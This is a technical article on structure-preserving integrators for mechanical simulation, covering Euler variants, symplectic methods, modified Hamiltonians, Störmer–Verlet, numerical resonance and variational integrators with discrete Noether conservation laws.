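# Structure-preserving integrators: simulating mechanics without creating energy or momentum

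## How a time step creates or destroys energy

An integrator is a rule for advancing a simulated mechanical system through time, and a structure-preserving integrator keeps one or more of the real system's conservation laws, exactly or within a known bound. A computer cannot follow motion continuously, so it calculates the forces from the current positions and velocities, computes the state a short time later, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. The simulated time between one state and the next is the time step, written $h$. Each step makes a small error. With the simplest integrators, the error changes the energy in the same direction every time, so a frictionless pendulum swings higher and higher or slowly comes to rest.

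According to Hairer's *Challenges in Geometric Numerical Integration*, numerical analysts began working seriously on the subject in the late 1980s under the name geometric numerical integration, mainly for long simulations of planets and molecules. Time-step errors also matter when an optimizer (a procedure that seeks high scores, such as evolution or reinforcement learning) searches a simulator, because it can select a motion that scores well by drawing energy from those errors, as happened with some evolved creatures.

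### One mass on a spring

A mass $m$ slides on a frictionless surface, attached to a wall by a spring. Its position $q$ is its displacement from the point where the spring is slack, its velocity $v$ is the rate at which $q$ changes, and its momentum is $p = mv$. The spring exerts a force $-kq$ on the mass, where $k$ is the stiffness. The mass has kinetic energy $p^2/2m$, the spring has potential energy $kq^2/2$, and each turns into the other as the mass oscillates. We use the angular frequency $\omega = \sqrt{k/m}$ in place of the stiffness because a full oscillation takes a time $2\pi/\omega$.

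The Hamiltonian is the total energy written as a function of positions and momenta:

$$H(p,q) = \frac{p^2}{2m} + \frac{m\omega^2 q^2}{2}.$$

The equations of motion follow from it. Hamilton's equations are

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}.$$

For the spring the left one comes to $dq/dt = p/m$, which is just the definition of momentum, and the right one to $dp/dt = -m\omega^2 q$, which is Newton's second law. The minus sign is what conserves energy. By the chain rule,

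$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial q}\frac{\partial H}{\partial p} - \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}\frac{\partial H}{\partial q} = 0.$$

This cancellation depends on taking all the derivatives at the same instant. An integrator steps from one instant to another, so the cancellation is lost unless the method produces it some other way.

### Four steps and their energy

Here are four integrators for the spring. They differ only in which values of $q$ and $p$ go into the right-hand side.

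| Step | New momentum | New position |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | $p_{n+1} = p_n - hm\omega^2 q_n$ | $q_{n+1} = q_n + h\,p_n/m$ |
| Implicit Euler | $p_{n+1} = p_n - hm\omega^2 q_{n+1}$ | $q_{n+1} = q_n + h\,p_{n+1}/m$ |
| Semi-implicit Euler | $p_{n+1} = p_n - hm\omega^2 q_n$ | $q_{n+1} = q_n + h\,p_{n+1}/m$ |
| Implicit midpoint | $p_{n+1} = p_n - hm\omega^2 \frac{q_n+q_{n+1}}{2}$ | $q_{n+1} = q_n + \frac{h}{m}\frac{p_n+p_{n+1}}{2}$ |

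An explicit step uses only known values. An implicit step has the unknown next state on both sides of its formula, so the program has to solve an equation to find it. For the spring, this means two linear equations, which are easy to solve, but a robot or a molecule usually requires an iterative solve at every step. The name "semi-implicit" is a little misleading, because here the program has no equation to solve. It updates the momentum first and then moves the mass with the new momentum, so the code can differ from explicit Euler only in the order of two lines.

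To see what explicit Euler does to the energy, put its new values into $H$. The terms in $pq$ cancel, but the squares of the two increments remain, and they add up to

$$H_{n+1} = (1 + h^2\omega^2)\,H_n.$$

The factor is greater than one for every state and every step size, however small. Suppose $h\omega = 0.1$, which is about 63 steps per oscillation. The energy then grows by 1% a step. After 1,000 steps, or 16 oscillations, it has grown about 21,000-fold, and the mass swings some 145 times as far as it did at the start. The added energy is spurious, meaning that it has no source in the model. A smaller step slows the growth but does not stop it. If $h$ is cut by a factor of ten, the same stretch of simulated time takes ten times as many steps, and the energy still grows 2.7-fold.

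Implicit Euler divides the energy by the same factor, $1 + h^2\omega^2$, at each step. After the same 1,000 steps, about 1/21,000 of the energy is left. Engineers often accept this because a simulation that loses energy does not blow up, but the damping comes from the step size, not from physical friction.

The energy also varies with semi-implicit Euler. If the mass starts from rest with $h\omega = 0.1$, however, the energy stays within about 5% of its initial value and keeps returning to it, because the step conserves a slightly different energy function, the modified Hamiltonian. Semi-implicit Euler takes no more computation than explicit Euler. MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robotics and machine learning, does not include explicit Euler, and *Computation*, a chapter of its manual, calls the semi-implicit form "strictly better".

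The implicit midpoint rule conserves the spring's energy exactly, and the reason fits on one line. The change in $H$ over a step is

$$H_{n+1}-H_n = \frac{(p_{n+1}-p_n)(p_{n+1}+p_n)}{2m} + \frac{m\omega^2 (q_{n+1}-q_n)(q_{n+1}+q_n)}{2},$$

and putting in the two midpoint formulas makes the terms equal and opposite. The trick works because the energy is quadratic. For a pendulum or a planet, the midpoint rule keeps the energy only approximately.

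### Carrying a patch of states forward

Each possible state of the mass is a point in a plane, with position across and momentum up, and a motion is a path through that plane. A small patch of the plane contains starting states with similar positions and momenta. If every point in the patch moves for the same length of time, the patch may change shape, but its area stays exactly the same. For the spring, with suitably scaled axes, the patch rotates rigidly about the origin. For a pendulum, wide swings take longer than narrow ones, so the patch shears into a streak and then curls. Poincaré proved in 1899 that every Hamiltonian motion preserves area in this way.

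A map with this property is called symplectic. With one position and one momentum, symplectic means area-preserving. With more, the patch has a projection onto the plane of each position and its own momentum, and a symplectic map preserves the sum of the projected areas, each signed by its orientation. An integrator is symplectic if its step is a symplectic map for every Hamiltonian system.

Cameron's *Symplectic Methods for Integrating Hamiltonian Systems* works out the area factors for the spring. Explicit Euler multiplies the area of any patch by $1 + h^2\omega^2$ at each step, implicit Euler divides it by that number, and the midpoint rule leaves it unchanged. The first two factors match the energy factors because, on the scaled axes, each of these steps is a rotation combined with a uniform enlargement or shrinkage. Energy is proportional to the square of the distance from the origin,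 so it changes in the same ratio as area.

Semi-implicit Euler preserves area because each step is two shears, and a shear does not change area. The first half of the step moves each point straight up or down by an amount that depends only on its horizontal position, like pushing a deck of cards askew. The second half is a sideways shear. The same argument holds for any force that depends only on position, not just a spring's, provided the mass is constant. Explicit Euler uses the old momentum for the sideways move, so its step is not one shear followed by another, and this argument does not apply.

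Preserving area limits how a time step can change energy near a rest state. Explicit Euler spirals outward from the rest state, gaining energy, so a patch of states around it grows. An area-preserving step cannot expand the patch this way, or shrink it by drawing it inward. Hairer shows the effect for a particle in a valley with two low points, at $h = 0.3$. Under explicit Euler, the states spiral outward from each low point, while under semi-implicit Euler they follow what looks like a closed curve.

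The difference is even clearer in a planet's orbit. In *Examples and Numerical Experiments*, the first chapter of their textbook *Geometric Numerical Integration* (2006), Hairer, Lubich and Wanner simulated an orbit with 400,000 steps of explicit Euler and with 4,000 steps of semi-implicit Euler, each a hundred times as long. Despite its smaller steps, explicit Euler spiralled outward and gave a completely wrong orbit, while semi-implicit Euler gave a somewhat distorted ellipse that slowly turned. Both methods make errors proportional to $h$, but the energy error also grows in proportion to the elapsed time with explicit Euler, whereas it stays bounded with semi-implicit Euler. The error in the planet's position grows as the square of the time with explicit Euler and in proportion to time with semi-implicit Euler.

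### Accuracy is a separate property

Textbooks usually rank integrators by order of accuracy. A method has order $r$ if halving the step divides the error at a given moment by about $2^r$. The three Euler steps have order 1 and the midpoint rule has order 2. Order describes how close the computed state is to the true one as $h$ becomes small, but not the direction of the remaining error, which determines how the energy changes over a long run. Hairer, Lubich and Wanner carry patches of pendulum states forward with six methods in *Symplectic Integration of Hamiltonian Systems*, a later chapter of the same textbook. A second-order method of Runge changes the area of the patches, while the first-order semi-implicit Euler preserves it.

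The best-known case is the classical fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, RK4, which evaluates the forces four times in each step and combines the results. From the energy equation that Liu and Brio (2024), in *Energy-superconvergent Runge-Kutta Time Discretizations*, derive for linear systems, one step of RK4 on the spring gives

$$H_{n+1} = \left(1 - \frac{(h\omega)^6}{72} + \frac{(h\omega)^8}{576}\right) H_n.$$

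At $h\omega = 0.1$, RK4 loses about 1.4 parts in 100 million of the energy per step. Losing 1% takes roughly 725,000 steps, or 11,500 oscillations, which is long enough for simulating a walking robot but far too short for the history of a solar system. The loss accumulates because every step removes energy. At the same step size, a spring that vibrates twice as fast loses 64 times as much per step. With $h\omega = 0.8$, Liu and Brio measured a loss of 28.5% over 100 steps. Beyond $h\omega = 2\sqrt{2}$, RK4 creates energy.

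RK4 can still be a good choice. MuJoCo's developers recommend it for systems that conserve energy or nearly do. They find it better than their one-evaluation methods even when those take steps a quarter as long, so that both use the same amount of computation. In one of their examples, the simulation of a complicated pendulum diverges quickly with the semi-implicit method but conserves energy well with RK4. The two-shear argument does not apply to the semi-implicit step here because MuJoCo works with joint angles, and in those coordinates the acceleration depends on velocity as well as position.

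The energy error can even shrink much faster than the position error as the time step is reduced. Liu and Brio construct a method with seven evaluations per step whose position error has order 4, like RK4's, but whose energy error has order 11. On a spring with $h\omega = 0.2$, over 400 steps, its largest position error was about 30 times smaller than RK4's, and its energy error was more than a billion times smaller.

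That result holds for linear systems and should not be expected elsewhere. Portillo and Sanz-Serna (1995), in *Lack of Dissipativity Is Not Symplecticness*, built an explicit fourth-order method that neither gains nor loses energy on the linear oscillator at small steps. They found that such methods do not in general share the advantages of symplectic ones on Hamiltonian problems, so conserving energy on the linear oscillator is weak evidence of how a method will behave on other systems.

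### Quantities worth keeping, and why no step keeps them all

A modeller may want to preserve other quantities besides energy. Linear momentum, the total of mass times velocity, stays constant when no outside force acts. Even explicit Euler conserves it, because the forces between two bodies are equal and opposite and cancel in the sum. Angular momentum, the rotational counterpart, is harder to conserve. For a planet under the sun's pull, explicit Euler increases it at every step, while semi-implicit Euler and the midpoint rule conserve it exactly. Symplecticity is also worth preserving for its effect on long runs. A machine with motors and friction should not have constant energy, so its simulation should instead preserve the power balance, meaning that stored energy changes only by the energy supplied from outside minus the energy dissipated.

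*Energy-preserving Variational Integrators for Forced Lagrangian Systems* (2018) states that an integrator with a fixed time step cannot preserve the symplectic form, momentum and energy together for non-integrable systems, which are, roughly, those with too few conserved quantities for an exact solution. The classic result comes from Ge and Marsden's *Lie-Poisson Hamilton-Jacobi theory and Lie-Poisson integrators* (1988). If a step is symplectic and conserves energy, and the system has no other conserved quantity, the step must follow the exact path, with at most an error in timing, but integrators are needed because exact paths generally can't be computed.

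The midpoint rule makes such a timing error on the spring. It preserves both area and energy, so every computed state lies on the true ellipse. But each step turns the state through an angle $2\arctan(h\omega/2)$ instead of $h\omega$, so at $h\omega = 0.1$ the simulated mass lags the true one by about 5 degrees of phase after 1,000 steps.

Tupper (2007), in *A Non-Existence Result for Hamiltonian Integrators*, showed that no practical integrator can conserve both area and energy for every system with one position and one momentum. Such an integrator would have to follow the true motion along each curve of constant energy, possibly at the wrong speed, but with the ratio of its speed to the true speed constant along the curve. Suppose it simulates a free particle from two distant starting points on the same energy curve. A practical integrator samples the energy function at only finitely many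 places, so one can add a slight hill of potential energy that begins at the second starting point and is zero at every place sampled in either run. The integrator then returns the same two results as before. Near the first starting point the potential is still flat, so the ratio is unchanged. At the second, the hill slows the real particle, so the same result implies a different ratio. The two points still lie on one energy curve, so this contradicts the requirement that the ratio be constant. The hill can be arbitrarily low, so the failure does not depend on exotic forces. Tupper left open whether an integrator built only for systems with, say, two positions and two momenta could conserve both energy and phase-space volume, the many-dimensional counterpart of area, but conjectured that none can.

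## Symplectic integrators and the nearby energy they conserve

A symplectic integrator does not usually conserve the true energy, but it conserves a slightly different energy almost exactly. For semi-implicit Euler applied to the spring, the conservation is exact, and a few lines of algebra give the conserved quantity.

### The spring's other energy

Set the mass to 1, so that momentum and velocity are the same number. Each step is

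$$p_{n+1} = p_n - h\omega^2 q_n, \qquad q_{n+1} = q_n + h\,p_{n+1},$$

and the quantity

$$I(p,q) = p^2 + \omega^2 q^2 - h\omega^2 pq$$

has the same value before and after it. To check this, put the new position into $I(p_{n+1}, q_{n+1})$. The two terms in $h^2\omega^2 p_{n+1}^2$ cancel, which leaves $p_{n+1}^2 + \omega^2 q_n^2 + h\omega^2 p_{n+1} q_n$. Putting in the new momentum then gives $I(p_n, q_n)$.

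The first two terms of $I$ are twice the true energy $H$, and the last is a correction proportional to the step size. The correction can never exceed a fraction $h\omega/2$ of the first two terms, so for $h\omega < 2$

$$\frac{I}{2 + h\omega} \;\le\; H \;\le\; \frac{I}{2 - h\omega}.$$

At $h\omega = 0.1$, the top of this band is $2.1/1.9 \approx 1.105$ times the bottom. The true energy is still inside the band after a billion steps.

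A nearby energy is useful only if its level curves are closed, which here requires $h\omega < 2$. Below 2, $I$ is positive for every state except rest, and its level curves are ellipses. Above 2 they are hyperbolas, so a state can go to infinity while $I$ stays the same. At $h\omega = 2.1$ the oscillation soon grows by a factor of nearly 1.9 per step, although the step still preserves area and conserves $I$ exactly.

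### The equation that the computed points solve

Ordinary error analysis compares the computed solution with the true one. Backward error analysis starts from the computed points and looks for a differential equation that they solve. Write the original equation as $\dot y = f(y)$, where $y$ holds all the positions and momenta and the dot means rate of change, and try

$$\dot y = f(y) + h f_2(y) + h^2 f_3(y) + \dots$$

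We choose the unknown terms so that the exact solution of this modified equation reaches the integrator's next state after a time $h$. The Taylor expansion of that solution is $y + hf + h^2(f_2 + \tfrac12 f'f) + \dots$, where $f'$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f$. Explicit Euler gives $y + hf$, so its $f_2$ is $-\tfrac12 f'f$. Comparing higher powers of $h$ gives the later terms one by one.

Hairer works out the result for a particle of mass 1 with potential energy $U(q)$. To first order in $h$, the modified equations are:

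| Integrator | Rate of change of $q$ | Rate of change of $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | $p + \tfrac{h}{2}U'(q)$ | $-U'(q) + \tfrac{h}{2}U''(q)\,p$ |
| Semi-implicit Euler | $p - \tfrac{h}{2}U'(q)$ | $-U'(q) + \tfrac{h}{2}U''(q)\,p$ |

The two sets of equations differ in one sign. For the spring, the explicit Euler equations give $dH/dt = h\omega^2 H$, which matches the growth of 1% per step at $h\omega = 0.1$. The semi-implicit equations give $dH/dt = \tfrac12 h\omega^2(p^2 - \omega^2q^2)$, so the energy rises while the mass is moving fast and falls near the turning points. To this order, the energy has no net change over a whole oscillation.

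The semi-implicit pair are Hamilton's equations for the modified Hamiltonian

$$\tilde H = \frac{p^2}{2} + U(q) - \frac h2 U'(q)\,p + \frac{h^2}{12}\left(U'(q)^2 + U''(q)\,p^2\right) + \dots$$

For the spring, the series sums to $I/2$ times a constant close to 1, which affects only the speed of the motion. Explicit Euler has no such function, because Hamiltonian motion preserves areas and the method's modified equation expands them at the rate $hU''$.

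A symplectic method has a Hamiltonian modified equation to every order, and the proof goes one term at a time. Suppose the first $N$ terms come from a Hamiltonian. Their exact motion over a time $h$ is then symplectic, as is the integrator's step. To leading order, the two maps differ by a displacement $h^{N+1}f_{N+1}$. With one position and one momentum, both maps preserve area, so the displacement field has no net flow out of any patch. On a plane, every such field comes from a single function through Hamilton's equations, and this function gives the next term of $\tilde H$. The argument carries over to more dimensions.

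In *Backward Error Analysis for Numerical Integrators*, Reich (1999) gave a short version of this proof that also covers other structures. If the true motion and the integrator both conserve some quantity, such as angular momentum, or both preserve phase-space volume, so does the modified equation at every order.

### Störmer–Verlet: kick, drift, kick

The same reasoning shows how to build better symplectic methods by splitting the Hamiltonian into kinetic energy $T(p)$ and potential energy $U(q)$. With only $T$, the particles drift at constant velocity, and with only $U$, they stay in place while the forces change their momenta, which is called a kick. A computer can calculate either motion exactly, but usually not the two combined. Drifts and kicks are both Hamiltonian motions, so any sequence of them is symplectic.

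A kick of length $h$ followed by a drift of length $h$ gives the two shears of semi-implicit Euler. The Störmer–Verlet method, also called leapfrog, divides the kick in two:

$$p_{n+1/2} = p_n - \tfrac h2 U'(q_n), \qquad q_{n+1} = q_n + h\,p_{n+1/2}, \qquad p_{n+1} = p_{n+1/2} - \tfrac h2 U'(q_{n+1}).$$

The step is symmetric because running it from the new state with $-h$ leads back to the old one. The modified equation therefore contains only even powers of $h$, and the method has order 2. It still needs only one force calculation per step, because the closing half-kick of one step uses the same force as the opening half-kick of the next.

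*Geometric numerical integration illustrated by the Störmer–Verlet method* (Hairer, Lubich and Wanner, 2003) traces the method back to Newton's *Principia* of 1687. In Newton's version, a planet coasts, receives a kick towards the sun and coasts again. He proved from the resulting triangles that the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, which in modern terms means that the step conserves angular momentum exactly.

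If a program merges neighbouring half-kicks, the loop becomes identical to semi-implicit Euler, except that the stored momentum is the value at the middle of the step. Semi-implicit Euler pairs each position with a momentum from half a step earlier, which causes much of its energy fluctuation. On the spring, Störmer–Verlet conserves $p^2 + (1 - h^2\omega^2/4)\,\omega^2q^2$, so at $h\omega = 0.1$ the true energy varies by only about 0.25%.

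Composing steps raises the order further. A Störmer–Verlet step of length $s$ makes an error proportional to $s^3$. Three steps in a row, of lengths $ah$, $(1-2a)h$ and $ah$, advance the simulation by $h$. Their leading errors cancel if $2a^3 + (1-2a)^3 = 0$, which gives $a \approx 1.351$ and a middle step of about $-1.702h$. The sequence is symmetric, so the next error term vanishes too, and the result is a symplectic method of order 4 with three force calculations per step. *Splitting Methods for differential equations* (2024) calls this the triple jump. Repeating the construction with the order-4 method gives order 6, and repeating it again gives order 8.

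The middle step runs backwards in time, and the three steps together cover 4.4 times the simulation's net advance. *Splitting methods with complex coefficients* (2010) recalls that every splitting method with real coefficients and order above 2 has a negative coefficient, so some backward motion is unavoidable in these methods. Backward steps do no harm in a frictionless system, but heat flow is unstable when run backwards. Complex step lengths with positive real parts avoid the problem but require complex arithmetic.

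### Near-conservation for exponentially long times

The modified Hamiltonian explains the bounded energy error if the computed points follow its motion closely. But its series generally diverges, so a proof has to truncate the series and bound the resulting error. Benettin and Giorgilli first did this for symplectic integrators in *On the Hamiltonian Interpolation of Near to the Identity Symplectic Mappings* (1994). In *The life-span of backward error analysis for numerical integrators* (1997), Hairer and Lubich expressed the bounds in terms of the original equation, and Reich simplified the proof.

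In outline, let $r$ be the order of a symplectic method and $\omega$ the highest frequency in the system. Suppose that

- the Hamiltonian is analytic, meaning that it equals its own Taylor series around every state;
- the step is constant and small enough, since a changing step would change $\tilde H$ as well;
- the computed trajectory stays in a bounded region where the Hamiltonian remains analytic, so two point masses may not collide.

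Then there are constants $C$ and $c$, independent of $h$, such that

$$|H(p_n,q_n) - H(p_0,q_0)| \le C h^r \quad \text{for all times } nh \le e^{c/(2h\omega)}.$$

The proof adds up the errors from each step. With the best cut-off, one step of the integrator differs from the exact motion under $\tilde H$ by at most a constant multiple of $h\,e^{-c/(h\omega)}$. The exact motion conserves $\tilde H$, so each step can change $\tilde H$ by only about this much, and $n$ steps by at most $n$ times as much. The true energy differs from $\tilde H$ by an amount of order $h^r$ at the start and at the end, and this difference dominates the accumulated change in $\tilde H$ until the time limit.

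Halving the step size $h$ squares the exponential factor $e^{-c/(h\omega)}$, so a factor of $10^{-6}$ becomes $10^{-12}$. Benettin and Giorgilli concluded that a simulation can follow the nearby Hamiltonian to within the computer's rounding error.

The proven constants are much weaker than what people see in practice. Reich's exponent contains a factor of 1/300, which the paper calls pessimistic. The theorem explains why symplectic simulations behave well, but it rarely guarantees that a particular run will do so at the chosen step size.

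Smoothness matters because each further term of $\tilde H$ needs another derivative of the energy. If the energy has only finitely many derivatives, the proof does not rule out a drift proportional to $h^N t$ for some fixed power $N$. One example is the energy of a stiff spring that switches on when two bodies touch.

### Why the series has to stop

Hairer, Lubich and Wanner show the divergence in a case simple enough to calculate. Let a given force $f(t)$ push a unit mass, and apply Störmer–Verlet. The modified equation is then

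$$\ddot q = f(t) + b_2h^2 f''(t) + b_4h^4 f^{(4)}(t) + \dots,$$

where the numbers $b_{2k}$ shrink roughly like $(2\pi)^{-2k}$. The derivatives of a typical analytic function grow faster than that. If the function becomes infinite at a distance $R$ in the complex plane, its $k$th derivative grows like $k!/R^k$, and the factorial eventually wins. The terms shrink until the power of $h$ reaches about $2\pi R/h$, then grow without limit.

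The best place to stop is at the smallest term, whose size is roughly $e^{-2\pi R/h}$, the source of the exponential in the theorem. For $R = 1$ and $h = 0.5$, that means stopping near the 12th power of $h$, with an exponential factor of about $3.5\times10^{-6}$. Halving the step moves the stopping point to about the 25th power and reduces the factor to $1.2\times10^{-11}$.

There is also a geometric reason why the series cannot converge. For a pendulum, semi-implicit Euler becomes the standard map of chaos theory after rescaling. At every step size, this map has a thin chaotic layer near the boundary between swinging and going over the top. If the series converged, it would give an exactly conserved energy that confined every run to a curve, and the layer could not exist.

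### Large steps and numerical resonance

The exponent $c/(h\omega)$ gives no useful bound once $h\omega$ approaches 1, and molecular simulations commonly run with $h\omega$ at about 0.5. Symplectic methods often still work at that value, though theory only partly explains why.

Hairer simulated a chain of masses joined alternately by soft nonlinear springs and stiff linear ones. With Störmer–Verlet at $h\omega = 1.95$, just under the stability limit, the energy error was very large, but it stayed bounded and did not drift. A different technique, the modulated Fourier expansion, explains this. It writes the motion as fast oscillations at a fixed frequency with slowly changing amplitudes. The method then nearly conserves

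$$H + \tfrac12\gamma\,|v|^2, \qquad \gamma = \frac{h^2\omega^2/4}{1 - h^2\omega^2/4},$$

where $v$ is the rate at which the stiff springs stretch. This is the same correction as for a single spring. Its coefficient $\gamma/2$ is about 10 at $h\omega = 1.95$ and about 0.03 at $h\omega = 0.5$, which accounts for the size of the errors.

The result excludes certain step sizes because of numerical resonance. Störmer–Verlet runs the stiff oscillation slightly too fast, at a frequency $\tilde\omega$ given by $\sin(h\tilde\omega/2) = h\omega/2$. At $h\omega = \sqrt2$, one simulated oscillation takes exactly four steps, and at $h\omega = \sqrt3$ exactly three. The soft springs then push at the same few points of every fast oscillation, so the effects of these pushes can add up instead of averaging out.

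The theorem therefore requires $|\sin(kh\tilde\omega/2)|$ to stay above a multiple of $\sqrt h$ for $k = 1, \dots, N$, and it guarantees near-conservation for times up to $h^{1-N}$. With three steps per oscillation, the condition fails at $k = 3$, so $N$ can be at most 2 and the guarantee lasts only for a time of about $1/h$.

Neither theory covers a system whose high frequencies keep changing. Hairer simulated 100 particles that repel at close range and attract farther away, with a highest frequency $\omega$ of just under 25. At $h = 0.04$, where $h\omega$ is about 1, Störmer–Verlet conserved energy well, which Hairer could not explain. At $h = 0.06$, where $h\omega$ is about 1.5, the energy error grew beyond the range of the plot.

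### A method that is almost symplectic

Volume preservation and time reversibility together cannot replace symplecticity. In *On Energy Conservation of the Simplified Takahashi–Imada Method*, Hairer, McLachlan and Skeel (2008) tested this on a close relative of Störmer–Verlet. The original Takahashi–Imada method adds a correction $\tfrac{h^2}{12}f'(q)f(q)$ to each force $f(q)$. The correction comes from a slightly altered potential, so the method stays symplectic, and it has order 4 after a small change of variables at the start and end of a run. Calculating $f'$ takes a lot of computation, so the simplified version instead evaluates the force at a shifted position, $f(q + \tfrac{h^2}{12}f(q))$, which differs from the corrected force only at high order in $h$.

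With two or more positions, no potential produces the shifted force. Carrying a particle around a small closed loop against it can take net work, so the method is no longer symplectic, though it still preserves volume and is reversible. Its modified energy changes at a rate proportional to $h^4$, and the long-run result depends on whether these changes cancel:

- For a particle in a cubic potential (the Hénon–Heiles problem), the error showed no drift over about two million time units.
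- With a fifth-power term in the potential, most of 100 chaotic runs showed an error that wandered like a random walk, growing as the square root of time. In one run, it grew steadily for 947,415 steps, while the trajectory stayed in a region where the contributions had mostly the same sign.
- For nine interacting particles, the error also followed a random walk, with a typical size of $3\times10^{-6}$ after 20,000 time units. The ordinary fluctuation of the true energy was about $10^{-3}$ and hid it.

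These drifts are small enough to ignore in many simulations, but nothing bounds them over long times. Strict symplecticity is not always necessary. For example, the trapezoidal rule is not symplectic, but a change of variables turns it into the implicit midpoint rule, which is symplectic. Methods of this kind conserve a modified energy, and McLachlan and Offen explain in *Backward Error Analysis for Conjugate Symplectic Methods* that they share the long-run behaviour of symplectic methods.

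Symplecticity is not always enough either. The simplified Takahashi–Imada method is symplectic for systems with one position coordinate, but Hairer and colleagues found a steady energy drift when they applied it to a lopsided pendulum that kept turning in the same direction. Over a full turn, the shifted forces leave a tiny net torque, of order $h^4$, which does work on every revolution. An ordinary pendulum does not drift this way because the contributions from its two sides cancel.

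If the angle is unrolled onto a line, the torque has a gently sloping potential, and the method conserves a modified energy that includes it. But the angle then keeps growing forever, so the trajectory does not stay in a bounded region. On the circle, the potential does not return to its starting value after one turn, so there is no single-valued modified Hamiltonian to conserve. Semi-implicit Euler and Störmer–Verlet avoid this problem on the same pendulum because their modified Hamiltonians contain only the original energy and its derivatives, which return to the same values after each turn.

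## Variational integrators: momentum conservation and optimal control

Semi-implicit Euler, Störmer–Verlet and the implicit midpoint rule all follow from the principle of stationary action. Integrators derived from this principle are called variational integrators. They are symplectic, so their energy behaviour is the same as before. The derivation also shows which momenta a step conserves exactly, and how to add motors and friction while still accounting correctly for momentum. The standard review is Marsden and West's *Discrete mechanics and variational integrators* (2001).

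### From an action to a time step

The Lagrangian of a mechanical system is its kinetic energy minus its potential energy. For a particle of mass $m$ with potential energy $U(q)$,

$$L(q,\dot q) = \tfrac12 m\dot q^2 - U(q).$$

The action of a path is the integral of $L$ over time along that path. Among all paths with the same start, end and duration, the particle's real path is one where the action is stationary, which means that bending the path slightly leaves the action unchanged to first order. This condition gives Newton's second law, $m\ddot q = -U'(q)$.

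A simulation has only a list of positions $q_0, q_1, \dots, q_N$ at times $h$ apart. A discrete Lagrangian $L_d(q_k, q_{k+1})$ is a formula that estimates the action over one step from the positions at its two ends. The action of the whole list is then a sum,

$$S_d = L_d(q_0,q_1) + L_d(q_1,q_2) + \dots + L_d(q_{N-1},q_N).$$

Suppose one position $q_k$ moves a little while all the others stay where they are. Only two terms of the sum contain $q_k$, so the sum is stationary if

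$$D_1L_d(q_k,q_{k+1}) = -D_2L_d(q_{k-1},q_k),$$

where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the derivatives with respect to the first and second position in the bracket. This is the discrete Euler–Lagrange equation. The principle compares whole paths with fixed ends, but the equation involves only three neighbouring positions. A program that has $q_{k-1}$ and $q_k$ can therefore solve it for $q_{k+1}$ and move on.

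To get a usable method, we need a particular $L_d$. The trapezoidal choice takes the velocity to be $(q_{k+1}-q_k)/h$ and averages the potential energy at the two ends:

$$L_d(q_k,q_{k+1}) = \frac{m(q_{k+1}-q_k)^2}{2h} - \frac h2\bigl[U(q_k)+U(q_{k+1})\bigr].$$

Putting its derivatives into the discrete Euler–Lagrange equation gives

$$m\,\frac{q_{k+1}-2q_k+q_{k-1}}{h^2} = -U'(q_k),$$

which is Newton's law with a finite difference for the acceleration. Momentum does not appear in it, but there is a natural definition:

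$$p_k = -D_1L_d(q_k,q_{k+1}), \qquad p_{k+1} = D_2L_d(q_k,q_{k+1}).$$

The discrete Euler–Lagrange equation then makes the momentum at the end of one step equal to the momentum at the start of the next. For the trapezoidal $L_d$ the two definitions are

$$p_k = m\frac{q_{k+1}-q_k}{h} + \frac h2U'(q_k), \qquad p_{k+1} = m\frac{q_{k+1}-q_k}{h} - \frac h2U'(q_{k+1}).$$

Solving the left one for $q_{k+1}$ gives a half-kick followed by a drift, and the right one supplies the closing half-kick. This is Störmer–Verlet.

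Other estimates of the action give other methods. Evaluating the potential energy only at the start of the step gives semi-implicit Euler, and evaluating $L$ at the average position gives the implicit midpoint rule. *Variational Integrators* (West, 2004) shows that an $L_d$ that matches the true action to within a multiple of $h^{r+1}$ produces a method of order $r$, so constructing a high-order method only requires estimating one integral more accurately.

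Any such step preserves area, and with one position the proof is short. Let $a$ and $c$ be the second derivatives of $L_d$ in its first and second argument, and $b$ the mixed derivative, which must not be zero. Two neighbouring runs differ by small amounts that satisfy

$$\delta p_k = -a\,\delta q_k - b\,\delta q_{k+1}, \qquad \delta p_{k+1} = b\,\delta q_k + c\,\delta q_{k+1}.$$

Solving for the new differences in terms of the old ones gives a linear map with determinant 1, because the same $b$ appears in both equations. West also gives the converse, that every symplectic integrator for a Lagrangian system is variational.

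West compared variational methods with RK4 for computing the long-run average kinetic energy of a lattice of masses and springs. At large time steps, RK4 made the lattice lose energy. With linear springs, where the exact answer is available, a first-order variational method needed less computation than RK4 to get within 1% to 5% of it. RK4 was more efficient than the first-order method at higher precision, but a fourth-order variational method was more efficient than RK4 throughout.

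### Why a symmetry fixes a momentum

Noether's theorem gives a conserved momentum for every continuous symmetry of the Lagrangian. The discrete version has almost the same proof, which needs only the definitions above.

Move every position in the simulation by an amount that depends on a number $\varepsilon$, for instance by shifting the whole system a distance $\varepsilon$ or turning it through an angle $\varepsilon$. Let $\xi_k$ be the rate at which $q_k$ moves as $\varepsilon$ grows from zero. For a shift, $\xi_k$ is the same vector at every step. Suppose that $L_d$ has the same value before and after the move. Its derivative with respect to $\varepsilon$ is then zero, and by the chain rule

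$$D_1L_d(q_k,q_{k+1})\cdot\xi_k + D_2L_d(q_k,q_{k+1})\cdot\xi_{k+1} = 0.$$

The two derivatives are $-p_k$ and $p_{k+1}$, so

$$p_{k+1}\cdot\xi_{k+1} = p_k\cdot\xi_k.$$

The next step starts with the same $p_{k+1}$, so the equality holds throughout the run. For a shift, $p\cdot\xi$ is the linear momentum in the direction of the shift. The proof makes no approximation in $h$, so the momentum stays constant even when the steps are so large that the computed path is badly wrong. A symplectic method does not guarantee the same for energy.

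Angular momentum works the same way. Take a planet in a plane with the sun at the origin, and let $U$ depend only on the distance between them. The trapezoidal $L_d$ then contains the positions only through three lengths: the distance between $q_k$ and $q_{k+1}$, and the distance of each from the sun. Turning both positions through the same angle about the sun changes none of these. A point $(x,y)$ moves in the direction $\xi = (-y,x)$ as it turns, so the conserved quantity is

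$$p\cdot\xi = x\,p_y - y\,p_x,$$

the angular momentum. Inserting the formula for $p_k$ turns this into

$$\frac mh\,(x_{k-1}y_k - y_{k-1}x_k),$$

because the kick points straight at the sun and contributes nothing. The bracket is twice the area of the triangle between the sun and two successive positions. So the equal areas that Newton found for this method in 1687 are a case of the discrete Noether theorem.

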